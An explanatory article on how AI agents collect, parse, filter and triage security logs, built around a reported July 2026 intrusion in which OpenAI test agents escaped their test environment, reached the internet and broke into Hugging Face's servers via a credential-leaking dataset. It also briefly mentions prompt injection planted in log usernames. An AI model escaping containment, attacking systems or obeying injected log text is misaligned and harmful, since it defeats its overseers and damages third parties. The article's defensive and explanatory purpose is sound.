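# AI agents that collect, filter and analyse security logs, and how people oversee them

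## What security operations do, and where AI agents come in

Security operations is the work of watching an organization's computer systems for attacks and responding to them. The team that does this is called a security operations center, or SOC. It relies on logs, the records that computers keep of their own activity. SOCs have long had far more records than people can read, so they use software to sort them. With language models, that software can now read a suspicious record, look up related ones and write a conclusion. Some security teams chain several such programs together, so that a human analyst gets involved only near the end.

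An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case for learning the vocabulary, because both Hugging Face and the company whose software carried out the attack have published detailed accounts.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into the servers behind it. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws with the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and targeted Hugging Face as a likely host of material about their test. They uploaded a dataset designed to make the server processing it return the contents of its own local files, including credentials. This worked at 04:38 UTC on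 Saturday 11 July. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the servers, and less than thirteen hours later the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security data when it was attacked. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the model separated likely signs of an attack from routine activity, and correlating those signs revealed the compromise. This is a single detection, and the company gave no figures for how often the system misses attacks or raises false alarms.

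It is also unclear how quickly a person learned of the detection. Hugging Face did not state in its disclosure when anyone first saw an alert. The phrase "earlier this week", written on a Thursday, points to Monday 13 July or possibly the Sunday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes a longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July, puts the last attacker action at 14:14 UTC on the Monday, after the security team had cut network access. People were therefore responding by then, more than 57 hours after the first credentials leaked, though they may have known much earlier.

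One of the repairs in the company's disclosure suggests that weekend paging had failed. The company improved its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", and the attackers had been busiest on the Saturday, with 7,677 of roughly 17,600 actions. The secondary accounts differ on the details. On noze's reading, the security tools produced signals that nobody combined into one picture. The security news site breached.company, which compared the final reports, says the tools correlated the signals correctly but rated the attack's severity too low. The second account fits better with the company's disclosure, which also says the alert was ranked too low.

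The decisions people made afterwards are better documented. They cut the network access, closed the flaws in dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the stolen credentials and started replacing others as a precaution. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem, adds in an article for the training institute SANS that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Nothing in the disclosure suggests that a model took any of these steps by itself.

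The team also had to find out what the intruders had done. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the longer account of 27 July, and Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 attacker actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. Much of the evidence came from the attacking agents' own logs. While stopping the attack, the investigators retrieved some of these logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and they matched them against the company's records. Doing this by hand was impractical, according to a passage of the same account that skybrian copied to a discussion forum in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company therefore used AI analysis agents to rebuild the sequence of events, decode the attackers' files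 and list the exposed credentials. The company estimates that this took hours, where the usual methods would take days.

The team first sent the attack commands to commercial models hosted by their makers, but the makers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The Stack's *Hugging Face hacked* quotes a 30 June statement in which Anthropic explained that it had deliberately set its cybersecurity filters to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign.

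Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, and doing so also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), Diana Kelley of Noma Security argues that no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way around the filters. That looks too strong, since the same article reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access program, though only after the incident. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an incident.

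### Logs, alerts and the people who read them

A log is a system's running record of activity, and an event is one entry in it. When a server opens a file, starts a program or uses a credential, it can record an event with the time, the account and the action. Telemetry is all the activity data that systems send to the security team. Nearly all of it describes routine activity by people and programs.

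An alert is a notice that some events look suspicious. It comes from either a model or a detection rule, which is a fixed condition that someone wrote in advance. For example, a rule might raise an alert whenever a privileged container (a packaged program with far-reaching control over the machine it runs on) starts unexpectedly. According to noze, the agents at Hugging Face had created a privileged container by 19:53 on the Saturday. Elastic, which sells security software, describes the agents' route inside Hugging Face as a conventional intrusion path, so rules that people wrote to detect human intruders could match some of the activity.

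Rules of this kind check one thing at a time, and the attack was spread across many systems. A SIEM (security information and event management) system helps with this by storing and searching security logs and correlating them, which means connecting entries from different sources that belong to the same activity. At 20:18 that Saturday, according to OpenAI, the agents extracted a key to Hugging Face's private network from a store of secrets. At 21:23, in noze's timeline, they enrolled a compromised machine in that network. Programs routinely read stored secrets, and new machines routinely join company networks. The two events become alarming when someone looks at them together, which a SIEM makes possible. In his SANS piece, Lee similarly says that each of the agents' probes in the early phase of the attack fell below the threshold at which anyone would have passed it on.

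Alerts then go to analysts, whom many SOCs divide into tiers. The first tier does triage, which means either closing an alert as harmless (a dismissal) or passing it on for deeper investigation. When software does the triage, passing an alert to a human analyst is called an escalation. The second tier investigates the alerts it receives by searching the SIEM for related activity and working out which machines and accounts are involved. Where there is a third tier, it takes the hardest cases and looks for attacks that raised no alert. This arrangement saves the most experienced analysts time, but they mostly see what less experienced people, or now programs, pass on to them.

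If the attack is real, the team moves to containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by isolating a computer or locking an account. Cutting network access at Hugging Face was containment. The machines were rebuilt later to remove whatever the intruders had left behind. Some of this work is so repetitive that teams write it as a fixed procedure and have software run it, called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A typical procedure for a stolen password might lock the account, end its open sessions and page the person on call. SOAR runs predefined steps in a set order and cannot detect when a case differs from the one the procedure was written for.

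### Where language models and agents fit

A language model takes in text and produces text. The text it works from when producing an answer is called its context, and every model has a limit on how long that can be. In a SOC, the context might hold an alert, a few dozen related events, some notes about the company's network and the instructions for the task. The model has general knowledge about attacks from its training, but its only information about a particular alert is what is in the context.

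An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps and may call tools to carry them out. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search for every use of a certain credential in the past day. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the model gives a verdict, its stated conclusion about the alert, or the program reaches a limit on time or cost. The tools the builders provide determine what the agent can do. A search tool lets it investigate, and adding a tool for locking accounts means it can also disrupt people's work.

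A program that shows a language model one alert and asks for a severity rating is not an agent in this sense, because the model doesn't choose which steps to take. Hugging Face calls the system that flagged the attack "LLM-based triage" (LLM is short for large language model) and uses the word "agents" only for the programs that analyzed the attackers' actions afterwards. The definition applies whatever an agent's purpose, so the intruders were agents too.

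When a team uses several agents, orchestration rules determine which agent runs when, what it receives and where its output goes. A rule might send every alert above a certain severity to an investigating agent, together with a day's logs from the affected machine, and page a person if the verdict is "malicious". These rules are easy to overlook because they contain no intelligence. But if breached.company's account is correct, the problem at Hugging Face arose around this stage, when the software had connected the related evidence but the result carried a severity that did not prompt anyone to respond on a weekend.

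### Counting right and wrong decisions

Judging a triage system takes at least two numbers. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a week, 50 of which come from real attacks, and assume for simplicity that each attack raises exactly one alert. A hypothetical system sorts them as follows.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 45 | 195 | 240 |
| Dismissed | 5 | 9,755 | 9,760 |
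| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the system catches, here 45 of 50, or 90 percent. The false-negative rate is the share it wrongly dismisses, 5 of 50, or 10 percent. These two rates always add up to 100 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, 45 of 240, or about 19 percent.

At 19 percent precision, about four of every five escalations waste an analyst's time, but the analysts now read 240 alerts instead of 10,000, and many teams would accept that. The five attacks in the "Dismissed" row are a concern because they sit among 9,755 harmless alerts that nobody plans to look at again. Lowering the threshold for escalation could catch them, but it would usually reduce precision by adding more false alarms.

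Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is close to useless here. The system in the table is right 98 percent of the time, but a system that dismissed every alert would be right 99.5 percent of the time and catch nothing.

The simplification that each attack raises one alert also obscures how much recall depends on whether one counts events or attacks. The Hugging Face intrusion was a single attack made of thousands of actions, most of which failed. A triage system could dismiss nearly all of the resulting events and still catch the attack by escalating one of them in time. Its recall would be terrible if one counted events and perfect if one counted attacks, so anyone who publishes a recall figure needs to state what they counted. The table also leaves out attacks that raised no alert, so a system can have excellent recall on the alerts it receives while the organization misses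 half of the attacks against it.

### Why a model cannot simply read the logs

Log volumes are too large to skip the rules and tiers, give a capable model all the logs and ask it what is wrong. If an organization's systems write 5,000 events a second and each event takes up 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they produce 432 million events and some 86 billion tokens a day. A model with a context of one million tokens could hold one second of those logs. Even the 17,600 recovered actions from the Hugging Face attack, without any of the innocent activity around them, would exceed that context, at about 3.5 million tokens.

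A team can split the logs into batches and have the model read each in turn. The model then reads everything, but no single batch contains the whole attack, so something else has to combine the results. The team also pays for the model to read every harmless event, which is why teams put cheaper filters in front of it. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups that independently investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents, spent roughly $400,000 in six days on AI agents to analyze transcripts, according to breached.company. That was one unusually deep investigation, whereas a SOC has to watch its systems every day.

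More context and cheaper models would not remove the noise. In the passages that skybrian copied, Hugging Face described the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". Lee says the evidence also included monologues by the attacking agents and the benchmark code that looked like rootkits. The METR and Redwood investigators found their analysis agents "often unreliable", and the agents sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. Those agents were reading transcripts of reasoning and conversation, which server logs mostly are not, so the problem may be milder in a SOC. It is still a reason to be careful about assuming that a model has understood everything it has read.

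Some log content is also unreadable until it is decoded. The attackers had compressed and scrambled their traffic, and noze reports that a plain scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the attackers' encoding. A model reading the raw logs would have had those remaining secrets in its context but would not have been able to use them.

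### From collection to action

So the data has to pass through several hands on its way to a decision. Products and teams divide the work differently, but these stages recur, usually in this order:

1. Collect: gather events from computers, networks, cloud services and user accounts.
2. Normalize: put events from different systems into a common format, so that the same account or machine has the same name everywhere.
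3. Select: choose which events or alerts deserve closer attention, and discard or set aside the others.
4. Investigate: search for related evidence and work out what happened.
5. Decide: close the alert as harmless or pass it on to a person.
6. Act: contain the attack, repair the damage, or do nothing.

A language model, a fixed rule or a person can do the work at any of these stages. At Hugging Face, a model helped with selection, people made the containment decisions, and analysis agents did much of the investigating, some of it after the attack was over.

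The order matters because each stage works with what the previous one passed on. If nobody collects a server's logs, no later stage can find an attack there, however good its model. If the selection stage drops an event, the investigating agent will not find it unless it has a tool for searching the full store and a reason to use it. The agent then writes a summary, which is often what the analyst reads. An analyst who sees the verdict and five events cited for it can check whether those events support it, but cannot tell from the screen whether a sixth event contradicted it.

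The central problem of oversight in such a chain is that the person at the end has formal authority over the outcome, but the earlier stages have already determined most of what that person can know. One response is to show the analyst more, but the chain exists because there was too much to look at.

Information also gets lost between people. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections, inside the company's research environment. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, the same kind of test that later led to the intrusion. They also found that the agents were using an internal software server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The server failed a week later and a second group of responders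 found signs of a takeover, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the open internet the next day.

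## Collecting logs and putting them into a common format

Suppose someone tries to log in to a Linux server named web04 as root, its administrator account, and gets the password wrong. SSH, the program that handles remote logins, writes a line to a file on the server:

`Oct 12 03:14:07 web04 sshd[2211]: Failed password for root from 203.0.113.9 port 50122`

A person can read this log line easily, but a detection rule in the SIEM can do little with it. Other software first has to copy the line off the server, split it into fields, rename the fields to match a shared standard, add what the organization knows about the machine and the account, and send the result to wherever the rule runs. Mistakes in these steps seldom produce an error message.

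### From the server to the SIEM

A small program on web04 picks up each new line and forwards it. Storing and searching every log is expensive, so somebody has to choose which machines get such a program and which logs it forwards. In May 2025 a group of national cyber agencies published a suggested order in *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*. They put logs from endpoint detection and response (software that records what programs do on individual computers) first, then those from network devices such as firewalls, then those from the Microsoft domain controllers that check logins for a whole organization. Containers come eighth and Linux auditing twelfth. The agencies call this a loose starting point for a typical enterprise network. A company like Hugging Face, where the intruders moved through containers and clusters of servers, would have to rearrange it.

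The agencies also advise teams to add sources gradually and to know what each one is for. Even within a single source, the agencies prioritise some events over others. For a firewall, they list blocked incoming connections and treat allowed ones as optional.

The White House memorandum *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires US federal agencies to have logs that can establish, among other things, which identity performed an operation, which network addresses took part, what data someone accessed or destroyed, and who changed privileges. The line from web04 helps establish the first two.

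The forwarding program usually keeps a buffer, a queue that holds each line until the next system confirms receipt, so that an outage delays lines instead of losing them. According to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), the August 2026 Logging Reference Architecture from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, favors durable queues over direct connections between individual systems. A rule can still miss a delayed line, because a rule that examines the past five minutes may already have run when the line arrives.

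Next, a parser splits the line into fields, and a mapping gives each field a standard name. One widely used standard is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, or OCSF. AWS, Splunk and IBM were among its first backers, and it is now a Linux Foundation project. OCSF defines classes of event, such as network activity or authentication, and a set of attributes for each class. The failed login becomes an authentication event:

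| Text in the line | Meaning | OCSF attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 12 03:14:07 | when it happened | time |
| Failed password | outcome | status |
| root | account | user.name |
| 203.0.113.9 | where the attempt came from | src_endpoint.ip |
| web04 | machine that received it | dst_endpoint.hostname |

A Windows machine records a failed login as event number 4625, and its field names can differ from those in another system's record of a failed login. Mapping both records to a common format gives them the same attributes, so one rule can cover both.

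*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that OCSF divides attributes into required, recommended and optional ones because many sources cannot supply them all. *CSTS* (2026) points out that OCSF and similar schemas standardize how an event is laid out but do not give a person or machine one lasting identity across products. For example, the same employee can appear as "jsmith" in one log and as an email address in another.

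Enrichment software looks up the account and the machine named in a log record in the organization's directories and adds what it finds to the record, for example that web04 is a production server and which team runs it. The lookup has to match the time of the event, because networks often assign an address to one machine for a few hours and then to another. The machine that has an address today may not be the one that had it during last night's login.

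Finally, a routing rule sends the record to a store. Vought requires federal agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Detections can run immediately on searchable logs. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA warns against letting the SIEM's processed version become the only durable copy. If the parser misread the line from web04, the error can be corrected later only from the original text.

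### Writing the parser or reading every record

Parsers need constant upkeep. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) reports that Google's security platform has roughly 1,000 parsers and receives more than 200 parser updates a month. The SSH logs in that study alone contained 98 message formats, and a failed login can appear in several of them. *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (Piet, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a handwritten parser that covered only successful SSH logins and needed a search pattern 3,616 characters long.

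An AI agent can take over this work by writing the connector, parser, mapping or routing rule, which ordinary software then applies to every record. Alternatively, a model can read each record as it arrives, but at the 5,000 events a second assumed earlier, that could mean 5,000 model calls a second. Luo and colleagues also object that a model's output can vary between runs, while a detection system must give the same result for the same input. Another problem is that attackers control some of the text in a log. They can attempt prompt injection by entering an instruction to the model as the username in a failed login.

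Having an agent write parsing code avoids most of this, though the agent still reads sample lines that an attacker may have influenced. A faulty parser repeats the same error on every matching line, which can do more damage than an occasional misreading. However, an engineer can inspect and test the code before it runs.

Piet and colleagues built a system of this kind, Matryoshka. A model groups similar sample lines, writes a pattern for each group, names the fields and maps them to OCSF. The finished parser needs no model. Setup took between 26 minutes and 19 hours, depending on the log. The researchers then ran typical analyst queries on five kinds of real logs:

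| Field names used in the query | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names the model had created | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| OCSF names | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Recall here is the share of relevant log lines that a query found. The model was good at extracting values from the text but much worse at matching them to standard attributes. Wrong matches are a problem because rules shared across sources depend on the standard names.

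These figures date from June 2025 and used the older Gemini 1.5 models, so a current model may well do better. However, two features of the test probably inflated the results. The researchers generated and tested the parsers on the same log lines, so the test included no new formats. They also made the answer key by correcting Matryoshka's own output.

Sieve, a system by Luo and colleagues, searches raw logs without a parser. An analyst asks a question in plain English, and a model that has seen examples of the log writes the search script. On complex queries, such as finding bursts of failed logins, Sieve's average error rate was 0.10, compared with 0.34 for scripts of the kind an analyst might write in under ten minutes. The two did about equally well on simple filters. Sieve looks most useful for investigations that involve an unfamiliar log, but it doesn't replace a shared schema for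 hundreds of rules that run all day.

Vendors describe agents that can do more. In *Beyond Log Reduction*, an account of a three-month review of such products, the technology reseller WWT says Databahn's platform can identify a new source, parse it and normalize its fields once someone connects it. It also says Edge Delta has an agent that investigates why a source has stopped sending logs. WWT gives no error rates for either product. Cribl, which sells software for moving logs, claims in *5 security data decisions AI should assist, not own* (2026) that teams using AI for schema mapping connect new sources in hours instead of days, but it wants a person to approve each mapping.

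### Templates and the cache

There is a compromise between writing a parser in advance and calling a model for every line. Programs produce most log lines by inserting values into fixed sentences, so a parser can ask a model about each sentence once and remember the answer. The fixed sentence with its gaps is a template. Details differ between systems, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Mask the obvious variables. Fixed patterns replace numbers, addresses and file paths with a placeholder, as in *VarParser* (2026). The message from web04 becomes `Failed password for root from <*> port <*>`.
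2. Search the cache, the store of earlier answers. *MicLog* (2026) looks first for an identical recent line and then for a matching pattern.
3. If there is a match, use the stored template and extract the values. No model call is necessary.
4. If there is no match, show the line to a model along with a few examples, and ask which parts vary. The model should recognize that "root" is a username and answer `Failed password for <*> from <*> port <*>`.
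5. Compare the new template with similar ones in the cache, merge it with any that describe the same message, and store the result.

The next failed login with this wording will match at step 2 or 3, whatever the account. The network-address logs in Piet and colleagues' dataset contain 377,653 lines but only 178 templates, so a model that got every template right the first time could handle all the lines in 178 calls. *Small Is Beautiful* (Wang and Huo, 2026) reports that even datasets with tens of millions of lines rarely have more than 5,000 templates.

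The cache also preserves mistakes. If the model treats "root" as a fixed word, a login attempt for "admin" doesn't match the template and is sent to the model, so the parser can correct the template. A template that is too broad causes more trouble. Piet and colleagues describe one that matches a successful login but stores the username and the source address together as the username. Every later line of that type then matches, so none is sent to the model for correction.

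Parsing accuracy depends heavily on the logs. Piet and colleagues compared Matryoshka with LILAC, a caching template parser that researchers still use as a baseline. A score of 1 means the parser grouped the lines perfectly by message format, and a line scores 0 if the parser mixed its format with another.

| Logs | LILAC | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, average | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| SSH | 0.92 | 0.99 |
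| Network-address assignment (DHCP) | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Linux audit | 0.13 | 0.99 |

The benchmark lines given to LILAC had their opening part, with the date and machine name, already parsed, while the security logs were raw and came from many machines. Matryoshka's lead on the security logs is partly due to the answer key and some human help with overlapping templates. But LILAC did so much worse on these logs than on the benchmark that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a parser will do on a SOC's logs. Some of the benchmark files are also more than 20 years old, and most have little to do with security.

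Parsers can also be less accurate with smaller models. When Wang and Huo switched two leading parsers to models with about eight billion parameters, small enough for many organizations to run themselves, grouping scores fell by 5.3 percent and template accuracy fell by 11.1 percent. Their own parser, EFParser, adds a check on each template before it enters the cache. With both on a small model, EFParser scored 2.9 percent higher on grouping and 7.7 percent higher on template accuracy than LUNAR, one of the two parsers.

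Averages over lines are also a poor measure of how well parsers handle rare messages. A parser could misread all 20 lines of an unusual error in the network-address file and still read more than 99.99 percent of lines correctly. *TRAIL* (2026) therefore tests parsers separately on frequent and rare logs, which seems more useful for security, where a single odd message may be the evidence.

### How data goes missing without an error

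The simplest failure is a source that stops sending logs. A software update can disable the forwarding program, a credential can expire, or an intruder can switch logging off. A volume baseline catches this by comparing how much arrives with how much normally arrives at that hour. Each source needs its own baseline, because if one of 40 similar servers stops sending, the total falls by only 2.5 percent, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. Some important sources send little most of the time, so a baseline may not show that they have stopped. For these, a team has to send the source a harmless test event at intervals and confirm that it reaches the SIEM.

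A baseline cannot reveal a machine that has never sent logs, so Vought tells agencies to compare log coverage with their equipment inventory. The targets are less strict than they sound, because the inventory can also be incomplete. At the first maturity level, which agencies must reach by 18 December 2026, the inventory must contain 70 percent of a system's equipment and the required logs must cover half of that, or 35 percent of the total. At the "Advanced" level, due in July 2027, the same calculation gives 81 percent of the total.

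A changed log format is harder to notice than a source that stops sending logs, because lines keep arriving. One version of a network-address program writes "bound to" before an address and another writes "IP=", so a parser for the first may extract nothing from the second. The log volume then looks normal, but the address field is empty. Counting unparsed lines and empty fields for each source reveals the change, especially right after a software update. A schema test, which checks that each record has the required attributes in the right format, may miss it, because a record without a recommended or optional attribute is still valid OCSF.

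Clock errors affect any rule with a time window. Luo and colleagues give the example of a rule that raises an alert after ten or more failed SSH logins from one address within five minutes. Suppose an attacker fails to log in twelve times in two minutes, four times on each of three servers. If one server's clock is ten minutes slow, the rule counts only eight failures, because the other four appear to have happened earlier. Vought requires agencies to synchronize their clocks to a designated time source. The SIEM can check for errors by comparing each record's timestamp with the time it arrived. A timestamp later than the arrival time means that a clock or time-zone setting is wrong, but a record that seems old may just have waited in a buffer.

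A routing change can cut a detection rule off from all its data. Suppose an agent changes the routing to save money, and login records now go only to cheap storage that the rule for failed logins doesn't search. The rule still runs every five minutes, finds no failed logins and reports no error. Cribl describes such detections as "healthy on paper while blind in practice". The team can't identify the problem from the number of alerts, because a working rule also produces none in a week without attacks. They have to count how many records each rule examined.

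### A wrongly mapped field that disables a rule

The same brute-force rule also shows how a mapping error gets past the obvious checks. The rule counts failures by src_endpoint.ip, the address the attempt came from. Suppose an agent writes the mapping for a new group of 40 servers and puts each server's own address in that attribute. This is an easy mistake to make because, as Piet and colleagues point out, OCSF describes the source as the source of the login activity, which could arguably mean the machine where the login takes place.

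An attacker at 203.0.113.9 then tries three passwords on each of the 40 servers within five minutes, 120 failures in all.

| | Correct mapping | Wrong mapping |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule counts by | attacker's address | server's address |
| Number of groups | 1 | 40 |
| Failures in each group | 120 | 3 |
| Groups with ten or more | 1 | 0 |
| Alert | yes | no |

If a mapping swaps the source and destination addresses, every record still arrives, every field contains a valid address, volume is normal and the schema test passes. Even a test attack can miss the error. An engineer who fails to log in to a single server twelve times from a laptop will get an alert under either the correct or the swapped mapping, because all twelve failures share one source and one server. To find the error, the test has to spread the attempts over several servers, or the engineer has to open the record and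 check that src_endpoint.ip contains the laptop's address.

Other mapping errors can cause false alarms. Cribl gives the example of an attribute that contains the address of a proxy, a machine that relays traffic for many users. The brute-force rule would then add up all those users' mistyped passwords and raise an alert. The team would at least see these alerts, but a tired team might respond by setting the rule to ignore the proxy, and it would then miss real attacks that came through the proxy.

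### Reviewing and undoing changes

Cribl advises treating AI-written configuration like program code, with a preview, tests and a person's approval before it goes live. It also recommends recording what the model proposed and who approved it, which helps later in deciding who was responsible. Cribl sells a product that people could use for this, but the advice is sensible. The amount of reading makes it difficult to follow. Matryoshka's corrected parser for Linux audit logs had 496 templates and 150 distinct fields, and few reviewers would check all of them with equal care. They can start with the fields that detection rules use, as Cribl also suggests, and compare the values with the original log lines.

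A saved set of sample log lines with known correct results makes the review depend less on people's attention. The team runs the samples through every new version of a parser or mapping and checks which results changed. The set should include rare messages and an attack spread over several machines. It won't include formats introduced later, so the checks on live data have to continue.

Someone also has to be in charge of collecting and formatting the logs. The security consultancy TrustedSec reports in *Logging is a Discipline, Not a Switch* that it repeatedly finds logging gaps when it assesses Microsoft directory systems, usually because organizations switch logging on and then don't tune or maintain it. It adds that logging involves several teams and that nobody is responsible for whether the data is useful.

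When a check finds a fault, rolling back to the previous configuration corrects only the records that arrive afterwards. In the example of the 40 servers, the team would also have to take the original lines from storage, process them again with the correct mapping and run the brute-force rule over the whole period of the fault. If the team had kept only the SIEM's processed records, it could still correct the swapped addresses, which are in the record under the wrong names, but it could not recover a field that the parser never extracted.

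## Choosing which events a model reads

Once the failed login on web04 is a clean record with the right field names, the next step is to decide whether a model should read it. A SOC collects so many events that paying for a model to read more than a small fraction of them would be too expensive. Models also get worse at finding a detail as the text around it grows. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o's accuracy at retrieving a relevant fact fell from 98.1 percent with 1,000 tokens of context to 69.7 percent with 32,000. Newer models probably do better, but a SOC's logs are also far longer than 32,000 tokens.

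### Deleting, archiving and withholding

When a team says it "filtered out" an event, it may mean that it deleted the event, usually before the SIEM stored it, or archived it in cheap storage outside the SIEM. It may also mean that it only withheld the event from the model's context, in which case the event is still in the SIEM, where people and agents can search for it.

A team can go back to events it withheld from the model or archived, but not to events it deleted. Suppose the team learns in March that a certain address belongs to an attacker. It can search January's withheld events for the address immediately. It has to load archived events back before searching them, and APMdigest's *Datadog Announces Historical Investigations for Cloud SIEM* gives this constant importing and archiving as a reason investigations take so long. Archived events are also deleted when their retention period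 ends.

Teams can delete information without thinking of it as deletion. If a pipeline stores one line for 500 similar connections and discards the originals, nobody can later find out how the 500 differed. Leaving events unindexed can cause a similar problem, since indexing is the step that makes a log quickly searchable. Datadog's *Cloud SIEM*, a product page, advertises detection as logs arrive, before "costly indexing". A rule can then check every event once, including events that the team never pays to index. But a rule written later can't check earlier unindexed events unless the team kept a copy.

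Withholding events is therefore the safest choice, and it also lets a team check its filter by reading a sample of the withheld events. But an agent will find a withheld event only if it has a search tool and a reason to use it.

### Fixed rules

The simplest way to select events is with a list of rules. Some rules pick out events for a closer look, and others exclude events that the team considers noise. Rules take little compute, they give the same result every time, and an engineer can read them.

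Rules for picking out events work poorly when attackers use ordinary tools. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) discusses lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised machine to get into another on the same network. Intruders often do this with SSH or other remote administration software. A rule that flags these connections also flags those made by administrators, and a team needs many rules to cover all the tools.

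Exclusions can do more harm, because a bad one produces no alerts at all. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a system built at Dartmouth College and Northeastern University. The system's queries excluded all addresses under googleapis.com, a common way to reduce noise. In one test case, the installer for the IcedID malware was on a Google hosting service under that domain, so the exclusion would have hidden the whole infection route. The researchers replaced it with narrower exclusions for individual subdomains. They could do this because the original exclusion applied only to queries, and the logs still contained the excluded events. If a forwarding program had applied the same exclusion on each machine, those events would have been missing from the logs.

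### Anomaly scores and Mambark

Somebody has to think of an attack, or at least of a suspicious behavior, before writing a rule for it. Anomaly detection avoids this by learning what usually happens and ranking events by how unexpected they are. If a model predicts the next event in a log, it assigns a probability to each event that could come next. The score of the event that actually comes next is

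`s(e_t) = −log p(e_t | earlier events)`

where `e_t` is the event at position t. With natural logarithms, an event that the model considered as likely as not scores 0.7, and an event with a predicted probability of one in a million scores 13.8.

Computing this score doesn't require examples of attacks, but it measures surprise, which is only loosely related to harm. The score is high for a new employee's first login and low for an intruder who uses a stolen password at the usual hour from the usual machine.

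Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, is testing a model of this kind, Mambark, with a small group of customers. Grislain, a scientist at the company, describes a system in which Mambark scores every event and an AI agent investigates the ones that score highest. Mambark has 96.9 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight language model, has 671 billion, about 7,000 times as many. Datadog started from an existing open model and trained it on hundreds of billions of security events to predict the next one.

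The software first groups events by entity, so that the model reads one connected history at a time. It then arranges each event into fixed fields and converts each field into a code from a shared vocabulary, so the same model can process both login and network records. Mambark is a state-space model, which carries a compact running state forward as it reads, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the sequence's length. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Grislain says Mambark can take tens of thousands of earlier events into account on a single GPU, which should help with attacks that unfold slowly.

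Mambark passes the agent about 10,000 of about 10 billion events a day, or one in a million. Grislain doesn't say what happens to the rest. If they stay searchable, the agent can look up events related to a candidate; otherwise it has to judge the candidate with much less evidence.

He argues that every event should be ranked because an agent searching the logs by itself finds only what it has already learned to look for. That seems right, at least for an attack that no existing rule or query describes. But with ranking, the agent depends on Mambark to put at least one event from each attack in the top 10,000.

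### The arithmetic of one in a million

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that a filter flags. Suppose that 100 of the day's 10 billion events belong to attacks and the filter flags all 100.

| False-positive rate | Harmless events flagged per day | Share of flagged events that belong to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
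| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

At a false-positive rate of one in a million, harmless events alone would fill the agent's daily quota. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be, because attacks are so rare among ordinary activity. A precision of 1 percent would be far too low for a human analyst but may be fine for a first filter, since an agent then sorts the events that pass.

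Missed attacks are the bigger worry. If an attack event is more surprising than 99.999 percent of 10 billion harmless events, 100,000 harmless events still rank above it, so it falls far outside the top 10,000.

The rank of an attack event also depends on what else happens that day. A large software update could produce thousands of events that the model has never seen before. With a fixed quota, these would push out other candidates. With a fixed score threshold, they would instead increase the number of investigations and the bill.

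One flagged event can be enough to reveal a whole attack, so the filter has far fewer chances to catch a careful intruder who produces five unremarkable events than to catch a noisy attack.

### What the benchmarks measure

Grislain reports these results for Mambark:

| Benchmark | Contents | Measure | Mambark | Earlier result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | supercomputer logs | F1 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
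| BGL | supercomputer logs | F1 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
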